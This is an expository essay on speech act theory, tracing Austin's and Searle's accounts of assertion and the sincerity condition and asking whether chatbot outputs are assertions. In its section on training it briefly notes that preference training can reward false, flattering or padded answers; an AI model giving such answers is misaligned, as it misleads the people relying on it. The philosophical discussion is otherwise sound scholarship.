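# Searle's sincerity condition and whether machine-generated statements are assertions

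## Speech acts, assertion and machine-generated text

When a station clerk tells a traveller, "The last train leaves at 23:40", the clerk makes an assertion, an act of claiming that something is the case. A chatbot that runs on a language model can print the same sentence in reply to the same question. Is the chatbot's reply also an assertion?

Much of the disagreement goes back to the American philosopher John Searle, who held that anyone who asserts something expresses a belief in it, whether or not they have that belief. A clerk who lies about a train expresses a belief that the clerk doesn't have. A language model may have no beliefs at all, in which case it is hard to see what its sentences could express. Philosophers argue about this in terms taken from the theory of speech acts, which J. L. Austin founded at Oxford in the 1950s and Searle turned into a system of rules.

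### What a speaker does with words

Austin's lectures, published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, distinguish several levels within one utterance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the standard account. The clerk performs a locutionary act by uttering words with certain meanings in a certain grammatical construction, here an English sentence about a train. In uttering them, the clerk also claims that the train leaves at that time, where another speaker might be asking, warning or giving an order. This is the illocutionary act, now more commonly called a "speech act". If the traveller believes the clerk and starts to run, the clerk has also performed a perlocutionary act by convincing the traveller and making them hurry.

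Unlike convincing, asserting does not depend on how the hearer reacts, so a traveller who distrusts the clerk and checks the departure board has still heard an assertion. Austin, however, thought that an illocutionary act needs "uptake", meaning that the hearer must notice the utterance and understand it in the right way. For example, a speaker has not warned someone who did not hear the warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this holds for assertion. If Bill says that the station is closed, unaware that Lisa has left the room, he has not told her, but he has still asserted it. By the same reasoning, whether a chatbot's sentence about train times is an assertion does not depend on whether the user trusts it.

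*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Austin's levels of speech act to a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to any calendar. The paper classifies the illocutionary act as an assertion that claims knowledge, then criticises the model for lacking the justification such a claim needs. This analysis assumes that the output involves an illocutionary act, which is the point in dispute.

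Austin also distinguished two ways in which a speech act can go wrong, misfires and abuses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains. If a passer-by with no authority announces a new name for a ship, the act misfires and the ship is not named. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still promised, but has abused the practice. A lie is an abuse in this sense, since the liar does assert. If a chatbot lacks beliefs, its sentence about the train might be a faulty assertion, like a lie, or it might not be an assertion at all, like the passer-by's failed attempt to name the ship.

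### Force and content

A sentence alone often doesn't determine which illocutionary act the speaker is performing. "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Philosophers distinguish an act's force, which is the kind of act it is, from its content, which is the proposition it concerns.

The German logician Gottlob Frege had drawn this distinction well before Austin. It is easiest to see when a sentence follows "if". Suppose the traveller says, "If the last train leaves at 23:40, we have time for dinner." The traveller asserts the whole conditional but not the clause about the train, and the conditional could be true even if the last train leaves at 22:15. Yet the clause must have the same content as when the clerk says it, because otherwise the traveller could not combine the two statements and conclude that there is time for dinner. The clerk's utterance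 has the assertoric force that the "if" clause lacks. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce made the point more broadly, observing that people can affirm, deny, doubt, ask about or command the same proposition.

Searle writes the structure of a speech act as F(p), where F is the force and p the proposition. The two vary independently. A speaker can assert the proposition that the door is shut ("The door is shut"), ask whether it is true ("Is the door shut?") or order someone to make it true ("Shut the door!"). Likewise, we can know that someone has made a promise without knowing what they promised. The formula fits assertions as it stands, but it has to be adapted for a question like "When does the last train leave?", which contains no single proposition. Semanticists since the 1950s have often treated the content of such a question as a set of propositions, one for each complete answer.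 On that treatment, a clerk who answers the question asserts one member of the set.

Not everyone accepts that force is separate from meaning. L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1964 that "I promise to read that novel" already means that the speaker promises, so force has nothing to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in their sleep has promised nothing. Searle took a middle position in 1968. He observed that a serious and literal utterance of the promising sentence, in the right conditions, is a promise, and he inferred that the meaning of some sentences fixes their force. The encyclopedia rejects this inference because the speaker's seriousness and the surrounding conditions also help fix the force. This seems right, and it implies that even if the chatbot's sentence matches the clerk's word for word, and may match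 it in meaning too, that isn't enough to make it an assertion.

There is some evidence that chatbot output varies in something like force. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that chatbots appear to ask questions, issue warnings, make recommendations, quote and play, as well as state facts. Researchers worry much more when a model presents a falsehood as fact than when the same falsehood appears in a short story the user requested. Users and researchers therefore sort outputs by apparent force, and they could hardly use chatbots otherwise. This sorting does not by itself show that the chatbot is doing different things, and Williams and Bayne offer the observation only as a reason to take that idea seriously.

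### Rules that create an activity

Searle (1932–2025) studied at Oxford, where Austin and P. F. Strawson supervised his doctorate, and taught at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1959. In *Speech Acts* (1969) he argued that speaking a language is a rule-governed activity and that its rules are constitutive, meaning that they create the activity they govern. Other rules, such as traffic laws, regulate what people could do anyway. The rules of chess are constitutive because without them people could still push pieces of wood around a board, but nobody could castle or give checkmate. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Just as a certain position counts as checkmate under the rules of chess, Searle thought, uttering certain words in certain circumstances counts as promising or asserting under the rules of language.

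Searle gave four kinds of conditions for assertion, covering the content, the situation, the speaker's state of mind and what the utterance counts as. The relevant state of mind is belief. The comparison with chess starts to fail here, because the rules of chess don't mention what a player thinks or feels. That may be why many people object to saying that a computer has asserted something, while few object to saying that one has castled.

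Peter Pagin, whom Williams and Bayne quote, holds that nobody can make an assertion unless the norm governing assertion is in force and applies to the utterance, just as nobody can play chess unless the rules of chess are in force. Philosophers disagree about what puts the norm in force for a speaker. Some think the speaker must understand it, some that the speaker must intentionally accept it, and some that others must be able to penalise the speaker for breaking it. A language model might meet some of these conditions but not others.

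Searle also wrote about computers, most famously in his 1980 Chinese room argument, which aims to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. That argument is separate from his 1969 rules, which describe human speakers and hearers who share a language. People who now draw conclusions about language models from those rules are making their own inferences.

### How a language model produces text

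A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights that training adjusts step by step. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic task as next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each possible next token:

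P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a language model might give "be" the highest probability. To produce text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer sequence. A chatbot that prints "The last train leaves at 23:40" has therefore produced the time in the same way as the rest of the sentence, token by token, with each token depending on everything before it. The earlier text may include a timetable that the user or another program has supplied. If it does not, the time may come from patterns in the training text, and may be merely plausible.

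Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses internet-scale text, often trillions of words. It produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a base model that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", outputs questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training data.

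Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further, usually first on examples of good responses and then on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that only the difference between two scores matters, so the raters need not agree on an absolute scale. Raters can prefer answers that are false, flattering or padded, and the training can then reward such answers. For some tasks developers can use a stricter check, in which a program tests whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code runs correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports the same general sequence, pretraining followed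 by post-training into an assistant, and says that the company engages workers to select preferred answers.

The inference that a chatbot cannot be asserting because it only predicts words is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It overlooks the later training, which shapes the model for purposes other than prediction, and it mistakes the objective used to train a system for a full description of what the system does. Their warning is fair, but rejecting a bad argument against machine assertion does not provide an argument in favour. Training also matters because a model that developers have trained for factual correctness has a better claim to be describing the world than one that merely continues text, and on some accounts of assertion that difference matters.

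### The question and three answers

Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a chatbot's sentences have meaning. They hold that if a user asks for the capital of Spain and the chatbot Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", that sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true. They think this requires no mind or intention in the machine, and they set aside whether Claude itself means anything by it. Their opponents hold that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the timetable makes a sentence about a train true or false whether a clerk or a chatbot produced it. That would still leave open whether the chatbot performs the same illocutionary act as the clerk.

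*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) argues that chatbots perform speech acts and have beliefs. It starts from what Cappelen and Dever regard as a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions and so have intentions behind them. They also argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. A chatbot that reliably gives the right train times would thus have beliefs about trains. The argument infers belief from the chatbot's answers, whereas a follower of Searle might have required belief to be established first. A sceptic can accept the steps linking answers to beliefs but conclude that the chatbot does not really answer questions, because it has no beliefs. The disagreement is then about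 whether the everyday description of chatbots as answering questions is better evidence than a theory of belief that excludes them. Cappelen and Dever say that it is, while most other writers on the subject begin from theory.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current systems do not assert. On their account, an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model with only pretraining fails the first requirement. A model further trained for correctness may meet it but still fails the second. Neither requirement includes believing what one asserts, so one can deny that machines assert without relying on Searle's condition. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) instead argues that speech acts require a grasp of other minds, that a grasp of other minds is a grasp of causes,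 and that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. The argument depends on this last claim, which can be partly tested by experiment because it concerns what models can learn.

The remaining answer is that chatbots partly assert. Williams and Bayne compare them with a toddler who, when asked what she did today, says "zoo!" She may only partly understand the words, her listener's state of mind and the norms for making claims, so it seems arbitrary to insist that she either asserted that she went to the zoo or did not. They call such speech proto-assertion and think chatbots produce it too, with a different mix of strengths and gaps. Green and Michel had argued in 2022 that asserting, like promising or betting, does not come in degrees. Williams and Bayne reply that children must acquire the ability somehow, and that they more plausibly do so gradually and piecemeal than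 all at once.

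## Searle's rules for assertion and the sincerity condition

Searle worked out his rules using promises before he applied them to assertions. In "The structure of illocutionary acts", the third chapter of *Speech Acts* (1969), he chose promising because it is a fairly formal act whose parts are easy to tell apart. He listed the conditions that must hold for someone to make a promise without defect, then derived his rules from them.

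Searle's list of conditions for promising has nine entries. Ogleznev (2019), in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, sets out all nine before criticising one. Three apply to illocutionary acts in general. Speaker and hearer must be able to communicate normally, which for Searle includes knowing the language and being conscious of what they are doing. The speaker must intend the hearer to recognise, through the meaning of the words, what act the speaker is performing. The rules of the language must also associate the sentence with that kind of act. The remaining six are specific to promising, and Searle sorted them into four kinds that reappear, with different contents, in his rules for assertion.

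### The four kinds of condition

The propositional content condition limits what a speech act can be about. A promise must concern a future action of the speaker, so nobody can promise to have caught yesterday's train. An assertion can express any proposition.

Under the preparatory conditions, someone who asserts a proposition should have evidence or other reasons for it, and it should not be obvious to both speaker and hearer that the hearer already knows it. A station clerk who has read the timetable meets the first condition when telling a traveller that the last train leaves at 23:40. If both are looking at a departure board that shows the time, the second condition is not met, and telling the traveller is pointless.

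The sincerity condition for assertion is that the speaker believes the proposition. The essential condition is that the utterance counts as an undertaking that the proposition represents an actual state of affairs. This undertaking distinguishes a clerk's statement about a train from a question about the same train.

Searle had earlier described assertion as an attempt to inform and convince the hearer. By 1969 he no longer thought so, because a person can sensibly say "I am simply stating this, not trying to convince you". If he was right, then even if a chatbot cannot try to convince anyone, that would not stop it from asserting.

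A few years later, Searle (1975) restated the rules in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, while comparing a newspaper report with the opening of a novel. The table gives both versions of the rules in paraphrase.

| Kind of condition | 1969 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional content | Any proposition | No separate rule |
| Preparatory | The speaker has evidence or reasons; it is not obvious to both parties that the hearer already knows | The speaker must be able to give evidence or reasons; the proposition must not be obviously true to both parties |
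| Sincerity | The speaker believes the proposition | The speaker commits himself to a belief in its truth |
| Essential | The utterance counts as an undertaking that the proposition represents an actual state of affairs | The speaker commits himself to its truth |

Most of the differences are slight, but the sincerity condition changed more. It first required the speaker to have a belief, and later required the speaker to be committed to having it.

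### Having a belief and being committed to one

The 1969 condition describes a state of mind, while the 1975 rule describes a commitment the speaker makes by speaking. Telling a traveller that the last train leaves at 23:40 doesn't change whether the clerk believes it. But it does make the clerk answerable for believing it, and a traveller who finds out that the clerk thought otherwise has grounds for complaint. A clerk who lies about the time still makes this commitment, while a clerk who believes the same thing but keeps quiet does not.

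In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, Searle and Vanderveken (1985) state that expressing any state of mind commits a speaker to having it, and that a speaker can be committed to a state without being in it. They add that these commitments extend to things the speaker never expressed. Suppose the clerk says that the last train leaves at 23:40, and that if it does, the station café stays open until midnight. The clerk is then committed to believing that the café stays open until midnight, even if the clerk has never thought of that conclusion. Commitment to a belief therefore cannot be a kind of believing, since people do not believe everything that follows from what they say.

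Searle gives lying as an example of failing to comply with the 1975 rule, because the liar doesn't really believe what he says. Taken word for word, though, the rule asks the speaker to commit himself to a belief, and a liar does that, so he would seem to comply. The rule makes better sense if it also requires the speaker to honour the commitment he makes by asserting, which he can do only by having the belief. The essential rule works similarly, because someone who asserts a falsehood has committed himself to its truth and fails to make the commitment good. On this reading, the 1975 wording still requires belief and explains how a speaker becomes subject to that requirement.

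### Insincere promises and lies

Searle had already used the idea of commitment in 1969 to deal with insincere promises. Suppose the clerk promises to phone the traveller if the train is late but doesn't intend to. The clerk fails Searle's original sincerity condition for promising, which was that the speaker intends to do the thing promised. Searle nevertheless thought that an insincere promise is still a promise. The clerk purports to have an intention to phone, and the promise is insincere because the clerk doesn't have that intention.

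Searle therefore revised the condition from "the speaker intends to do it" to, in effect, "the speaker takes responsibility for intending to do it". He also removed the word "sincerely" from the analysis, so that it covers both honest and dishonest promises. As evidence, he pointed out that "I promise to phone, but I don't intend to" is absurd. If promising did not make the speaker answerable for having the intention, it would be hard to see why the two halves of the sentence clash.

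The wording of the revision matters for machines because it still requires an intention. The speaker no longer has to intend to do the act, but he must intend the utterance to make him responsible for intending to do it. The dishonest clerk meets this requirement because he intends to be taken as someone who will phone, and to be answerable accordingly, even though he doesn't intend to phone.

The same applies to lies, with belief in place of intention. The lying clerk does not believe that the last train leaves at 23:40 but takes responsibility for believing it. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), Searle claimed more generally that a speaker who performs an act with a propositional content expresses some attitude to that content, even if the speaker is insincere and does not have the attitude. People express a belief when they assert, an intention when they promise, and regret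 when they apologise. Searle and Vanderveken explicitly conclude that a lie can be a successful assertion.

They also warn that "express" has two senses, since people express propositions and also express feelings and attitudes, such as fear or belief. The sincerity condition concerns attitudes. A chatbot's sentence could therefore express a proposition about a train, as Stone and Stojnić hold that such sentences do, even if the chatbot has not expressed a belief about the train.

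### Acts that succeed with a defect

In the 1969 chapter, Searle observed that an act can have various defects and that only some of them prevent it from taking place. He wrote that a speaker may perform an act without meeting a condition that belongs to the notion of that act. His lists give the conditions for an act that is both successful and free of defects.

Searle and Vanderveken distinguish three outcomes of a speech act. If one private citizen says to another "I hereby excommunicate you", the act fails because the speaker has no power to excommunicate anyone. If someone makes a statement on very poor evidence, the act succeeds but is defective. If nothing is wrong, the act is both successful and non-defective. Searle and Vanderveken complain that Austin's term "infelicitous" covers both the failed excommunication and the badly supported statement. This is a little unfair to Austin,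 because he draws much the same distinction between misfires and abuses.

According to Searle and Vanderveken, a speaker performs an act successfully and without defect when four things hold:

1. The speaker achieves the point of the act, in the required way and with the required strength.
2. The speaker expresses a proposition of a suitable kind.
3. The preparatory conditions hold, and the speaker takes it for granted that they do.
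4. The speaker expresses the relevant state of mind and is in that state.

The last requirement has two parts. The speaker must express the state of mind for the act to succeed at all, but the act can succeed even if the speaker is not in that state, as in a lie. An insincere act of this kind is successful but defective. Searle and Vanderveken recognise only one other way for an act to be so, which is for certain of its preparatory conditions to fail.

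How can a rule help define an activity if people can break it and still be engaged in the activity? Searle is not entirely consistent about this. In the paper on fiction he says that constitutive rules define assertion, but a few pages later he says that a liar breaks a regulative rule. McKenna, in *Assertion, Complexity and Sincerity*, proposes a solution by looking again at chess. Some rules of chess fix what a player may do. For example, bishops must move diagonally, so pushing one sideways does not count as a move. Other rules concern what players should be trying to do, such as taking pieces and giving checkmate. A player who keeps passing up free pieces is still playing chess, but badly. McKenna places the propositional content and essential conditions in the first group, and the preparatory and sincerity conditions in the second. All of these conditions help define assertion, but an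 attempt fails to be an assertion only if it violates a condition in the first group.

The table below applies Searle's conditions to four clerks, each of whom says "The last train leaves at 23:40" to a traveller who has asked.

| Clerk | The clerk's position | Condition that fails | Does the clerk assert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Has read the current timetable, believes it and is right | None | Yes |
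| Lying | Knows that the last train leaves at 22:15 | Sincerity; also preparatory, since the clerk has no reason to think 23:40 is right | Yes, defectively |
| Guessing | Hasn't looked and names a likely time | Preparatory; also sincerity, if the clerk doesn't believe the guess | Yes, defectively |
| Mistaken | Has read a timetable that changed this morning, and believes it | None on the 1969 list, though the statement is false | Yes |

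The liar in the table breaks two rules, but a liar can break only the sincerity condition. Suppose a clerk reads 23:40 in the timetable, wrongly takes it for a misprint, and passes it on to a traveller in the hope that the traveller will miss the train. The clerk has evidence and the statement is true, but the clerk does not believe it. The clerk has still made an assertion, and has lied in Searle and Vanderveken's sense of saying something one does not believe.

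If the guessing clerk said "At a guess, 23:40", the clerk would be making a guess, which needs no evidence. The fault in the table comes from presenting a guess as a plain statement of fact.

The mistaken clerk is the hardest to classify. This clerk has reasons and believes what they support, and so meets every condition on the 1969 list. In 1975, however, Searle counts being false or mistaken as a way an assertion can go wrong, presumably because the speaker is committed to the truth of a proposition that isn't true. McKenna places the fault in the preparatory condition, strengthening it to require knowledge rather than evidence. In McKenna's example, a woman sees fake snow through her window and says that there is snow outside. Her assertion is defective because she doesn't know that there is snow outside, but she isn't insincere. On either view, the clerk with the old timetable has asserted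 something.

### What follows for a speaker without beliefs

Searle's rules as they stand do not show that chatbots cannot assert, even if asserting means expressing a belief and chatbots have no beliefs. The lying clerk asserts something without believing it. The argument also needs the premise that something with no beliefs at all cannot express one. That may well be true, since the liar lacks one particular belief but has plenty of others, including beliefs about what the traveller will conclude. The rules don't cover a speaker who has none.

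The same gap appears in the definition of a lie as a statement the speaker doesn't believe. If this definition applied to a chatbot with no beliefs, everything the chatbot stated would be a lie, including a correct train time. Hardly anyone would accept that. The definition probably assumes a speaker who has beliefs and departs from them.

Someone who follows Searle can have reasons other than the absence of belief for denying that chatbots assert. Searle and Vanderveken hold that the force of an utterance depends on the speaker's intentions, so a system with no intentions would produce sentences with no force. Searle's general conditions of 1969 include being conscious of what one is doing, which a system without consciousness would fail to meet. Searle also distinguishes a liar, who breaks the rules of assertion, from a novelist writing a story, who isn't subject to them and doesn't assert.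 A chatbot might also not be subject to these rules, even though it isn't telling a story. Each of these arguments needs its own premises about intention, consciousness or rules, which don't follow from the absence of belief.

### Whether an insincere promise is a promise

All this assumes that Searle was right about insincerity. Ogleznev argues that he was wrong, and that a person who says "I promise" without intending to act has not promised anything. Ogleznev explicitly leaves lying aside, but if the same reasoning held for assertion, lies would not be assertions, and a chatbot that lacked beliefs could not make assertions either.

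Under Searle's sincerity rule, a speaker is to use the words "I promise" only when intending to do the act. One of Ogleznev's arguments is that anyone who accepts that people can promise without the intention must, to be consistent, give up the rule. But people can break a rule about when to do something and still do it, just as a driver who goes through a red light is still driving.

Ogleznev also objects that the revised condition fails to separate sincere promises from insincere ones, since both kinds of speaker take responsibility for an intention, and that Searle does not explain how being responsible for intending to do something differs from being obliged to do it. The first objection misses the purpose of the revision, which Searle meant to cover both kinds of promise. They still differ in whether the speaker has the intention. The second objection is fairer, because Searle says little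 on the point, but examples show a difference. A clerk who promises to phone and means to, but faints at the desk, has failed to do what was promised without having been insincere. If the clerk never meant to phone and does so only because a supervisor insists, the promise is kept but was insincere.

Ogleznev also draws on the linguist Inge Egner's research on promising in West Africa, including among Koma speakers in rural Ghana. There a person may say "I will come to the ceremony" when both parties know that the speaker won't come. Refusing outright would suggest indifference to the relationship, so the speaker says what courtesy requires. Nobody feels deceived, and the question of sincerity doesn't arise. Ogleznev takes this as evidence that Searle's conditions don't describe promising in every language. He may be right, but the example doesn't support the view that promising requires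 an intention to act. It isn't a promise in Searle's sense because neither party treats the speaker as bound to come, so the essential condition is not met. The traveller, by contrast, does take the dishonest clerk to be bound.

Ogleznev's main example is a man who promises his wife that he will spend the evening with her and adds that he will spend the same evening with his friends. Ogleznev treats the second half as amounting to "I will not spend it with you", so the man takes the promise back as he makes it. His wife can't tell what he intends, and it is reasonable to say that he has not promised. An ordinary insincere promise is different because the speaker hides the lack of intention. If the man promises his wife the evening while planning to spend it elsewhere, she understands him, relies on what he said and can later accuse him of breaking his word. On Ogleznev's account she would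 be wrong, because there was never a promise to break. This is a serious problem for the account, and it would be worse for assertion, because we could complain only that a liar had seemed to tell us something, not that he had told us something false.

Ogleznev makes an exception for oaths of office, where he thinks sincerity does not matter. An incoming president who swears to uphold the constitution with no intention of doing so has still taken the oath. Ogleznev explains the exception by the formality of the occasion. But if a formal setting can bind an insincere speaker, he needs an argument that the ordinary practice of giving one's word cannot.

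### Assertives and hypotheses

In his 1975 taxonomy, Searle sorted illocutionary acts into five classes, mainly by three features. The most important is the point of the act, which corresponds to the essential condition. The second is the state of mind the speaker expresses. The third is direction of fit, which Searle explained with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops in a supermarket from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The two lists may end up identical. If the detective makes a mistake, changing a word on the list can correct it, because that list is supposed to match what the man bought. But if the man buys pork chops instead of bacon, he can't correct the mistake by changing his list, because his purchases were supposed to match it.

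Assertions are like the detective's list. They belong to a class that Searle first called "representatives" and later "assertives", and for which he gave the formula

⊢ ↓ B(p)

The sign ⊢ stands for the point of the class, which is to commit the speaker to the truth of a proposition. The arrow means that the words have to fit the world, and B(p) is the expressed belief that p. The other four classes are directives, such as orders and requests; commissives, such as promises; expressives, such as thanks and apologies; and declarations, such as resigning or declaring war. Declarations generally have no sincerity condition. A person can't lie by declaring war, but an umpire can lie by calling a player out, because the umpire is also making a claim about what happened.

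The assertives include predicting, reporting, reminding, testifying and boasting. Searle and Vanderveken define many of them as plain assertion with one feature changed. A prediction must be about the future. Someone who reminds a hearer of a fact assumes that the hearer once knew it and may have forgotten it. Others differ in strength, with suggesting one degree weaker than asserting and insisting one degree stronger.

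The belief condition is hard to apply to assertives at the weak end of the scale. If hypothesising is an assertive, it should express belief in the hypothesis, but researchers often put forward a hypothesis to test it without believing it, and some expect to refute it. Searle answered that "belief" and "commitment" name dimensions along which acts vary, and that the degree of either may approach or even reach zero. In his view, hypothesising that something is so is still the same kind of act as flatly stating it, whereas requesting is a different kind.

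If zero belief satisfies the condition, as this answer allows, then the condition excludes nothing. Someone who asks a friend to shut the door could also be said to express zero belief that the door is shut, but the request is not a kind of assertion. Searle and Vanderveken's later definitions are more careful. They treat hypothesising and conjecturing as weak forms of asserting for which the speaker should have at least some evidence, whereas a guess may have none. This works for a researcher who thinks that a hypothesis has some support, but not for one who proposes it in order to refute it. That researcher seems to be recommending the proposition for investigation, and it would be simpler to remove such acts from the class.

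Either way, the sincerity condition on plain assertion does not change. Machine assertion cannot be defended by saying that a chatbot asserts with a degree of belief of zero, because the zero was meant for acts weaker than assertion, such as hypothesizing. A chatbot's unhedged statement that the last train leaves at 23:40 does not look like a hypothesis, and a traveller who hurries to the station because of it has not treated it as one.

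### A teacher who does not believe the lesson

The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey described a more troubling case in 2007. Stella, a schoolteacher, believes in creationism as a matter of faith. She recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks it is her duty to teach what the evidence supports. After preparing her lesson from reliable sources, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, yet she seems to have done nothing wrong, and her pupils learn something from her.

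Lackey called statements of this kind selfless assertions and used them against the view that people should assert only what they know. She held that it is enough for the proposition to be reasonable for the speaker to believe and for the speaker to assert it partly for that reason. Under Searle's rules, Stella has asserted that humans evolved, since her utterance counts as an undertaking that they did, and she has excellent evidence. But she fails the sincerity condition, so her assertion is defective and belongs in the same category as the lying clerk's. Searle and Vanderveken's definition would even make it a lie, which is hard to accept when a teacher is trying to give her pupils the best-supported account.

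A defender of Searle can reply that "defective" does not imply blame. McKenna, writing about rules of assertion more generally, points out that people can break a rule without deserving blame, for instance when they have a good reason. Stella has one. Some evidence also suggests that the condition applies to her. If she told the class "Humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but I don't believe it", the pupils would be puzzled about what she was telling them. She can avoid the oddity by saying "Biologists have found that humans evolved", but that is a different statement, which she does believe.

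Another reply is that Stella speaks for the school or for the science of biology, so her own beliefs matter no more than a press officer's. This may be partly true of teachers, but Lackey's description doesn't require it. Stella could say the same thing, for the same reasons, to a neighbour's child who asks where people came from.

The defence based on blameless rule-breaking saves Searle's classification, but it weakens the idea that an assertion without belief is always defective. If we want reliable information from a speaker, Stella's respect for the evidence serves us better than a sincere statement of her faith would. People who ask a chatbot for a train time probably want much the same thing, and would not care whether it believes its answer. The comparison is limited, because Stella weighed the evidence, understood what her pupils would take her to be telling them and put aside a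 belief of her own. Her case shows that a speaker can properly assert something against her beliefs, but it does not show that a speaker with no beliefs can properly assert anything.

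## Whether something without beliefs can express a belief

Stella and the lying clerk both have plenty of other beliefs, and anyone who thinks that machines cannot assert has to explain why those matter. One explanation is that expressing a belief takes the ability to have beliefs, even if it doesn't take the belief itself. This gives an argument with three premises:

1. To assert something is to express a belief in it.
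2. Only something able to have beliefs can express a belief.
3. A language model is not able to have beliefs.

It follows that a language model does not assert anything. The first premise is Searle's, and his followers have to add the second. The third depends on what happens inside language models, where researchers have begun to look for states that resemble beliefs.

The lying clerk passes the test in the second premise because the clerk is able to believe that the last train leaves at 23:40, despite believing something else. A thermometer on the platform doesn't pass, because it has never believed anything. If it shows 19°C when the temperature is 25°C, it is faulty, but nobody would accuse it of lying, since the reading doesn't contradict anything the thermometer believes.

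Williams and Bayne find it plausible that the requirement is narrower, and that speakers must be able to believe or disbelieve the propositions their utterances express. The two versions can give different results for a six-year-old who repeats a parent's remark that interest rates are too high. The child has many beliefs but may not be able to have that one. On the narrower version, a machine might be able to assert things about arithmetic but not about the taste of coffee.

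Williams and Bayne also doubt that the ability to believe is always all-or-nothing. It is hard to say whether some animals and very young children have beliefs, or whether a delusion is a belief, and "partly" may be the best answer. If it is also the best answer for language models, the argument shows at most that they don't fully assert, which is Williams and Bayne's own view. They add that chatbots, unlike thermometers or recorded announcements, often defend, explain, or withdraw a statement when a user objects. They consider this a reason to take machine assertion seriously, but not proof of it.

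### A machine that cannot lie

Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self* (1973), imagined a machine that gathers information through sensors, draws something like inferences from it and prints the results. The machine distinguishes propositions it puts forward as true from those it merely supposes in the course of an argument. Its internal states can be true or false, and some depend on others roughly as a conclusion depends on evidence. Williams nevertheless denied that these states were beliefs and called them "B-states".

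The machine cannot be insincere. It prints whatever its internal state determines, and if a fault makes it print something else, that is a malfunction rather than an attempt to mislead. Williams thought full belief requires being able to say something other than what one believes, and being able to keep quiet about what one believes. He said even the word "assertion" needed scare quotes when applied to this machine, because our concept of assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe".

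Williams starts from the machine's inability to speak insincerely and concludes that it has no beliefs, whereas the three-premise argument starts from the absence of beliefs. If he is right, the abilities to believe and to assert depend on each other. Buying and selling also depend on each other, so this is not a flaw in itself, but it makes it hard to show that a machine lacks one ability without already assuming that it lacks the other.

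It is also doubtful that belief requires the ability to be insincere. Suppose a drug makes someone blurt out everything she thinks. She can't lie or keep quiet, but she hasn't lost her beliefs. Williams could reply that she acquired them when she could still choose what to say. That reply doesn't cover a two-year-old who hasn't learned to lie, although Williams might say that the child's beliefs are not yet full beliefs.

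Williams thought his machine could know things, such as when an aircraft leaves. He observed that when we ask who knows the departure time, we usually want a reliable source of information, and the machine can be one. He therefore rejected the principle that whatever knows something also believes it. Cappelen and Dever use that principle to argue that a chatbot that answers reliably has beliefs. On Williams's view, a chatbot with a current timetable might know when the last train leaves without believing it or being able to assert it in the full sense.

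Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, uses Williams's point in arguing that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless and that people who converse with chatbots are engaged in make-believe. As Mallory presents the argument, only someone who could choose to assert insincerely can assert sincerely, and a machine has no will to make that choice with, so its outputs are not assertions. Williams and Bayne cite Mallory as objecting to machine assertion on the ground that an asserter must be able to believe.

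This conclusion is broader than Williams's. He described one machine, with a direct route from its states to its print-out, and allowed that we might properly ascribe beliefs to some other machine. Mallory applies the point to all present chatbots, from simple rule-based programs to ChatGPT, while allowing that future systems may differ. It isn't obvious that a language model is relevantly like Williams's machine. If a user asks a chatbot to play a dishonest clerk, it may print the wrong time even when it has the correct timetable. This might involve something like a decision, or it might only be a longer mechanical route from input to output.

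### Four accounts of expressing

The second premise, that something without beliefs cannot express one, seems obvious partly because of one ordinary meaning of "express". When someone groans after missing a train, the groan expresses disappointment because disappointment caused it. In this sense, nothing can express a state without being in it. But then a liar does not express a belief in what he says, and since liars do make assertions, the first premise, that asserting something requires expressing a belief in it, would be false. The argument needs a single sense of "express" in which a liar can express a belief he doesn't have, but something incapable of having beliefs can't express one.

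The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several attempts to explain how assertion relates to belief even when the speaker is lying. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish proposed in 1979 that to express a belief is to intend the hearer to take one's utterance as a reason to think that one has the belief, and to intend the hearer to recognise this intention. The lying clerk meets this definition, since the clerk wants the traveller to think that the clerk believes there is a train at 23:40.

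Bach and Harnish's definition mentions the speaker's belief only as something the hearer is to think the speaker has, and doesn't say that the speaker must be able to believe anything. But it is hard to see how a system without beliefs could have the intention the definition requires. To intend the traveller to take the words as a reason for something, the clerk must at least think that the traveller is there and may understand English. So the second premise seems to be true on this account, but only because a speaker needs beliefs about hearers. A machine that had beliefs about its users but could not have any about trains might still express a belief about a train. The account therefore doesn't support Williams and Bayne's narrower version of the requirement.

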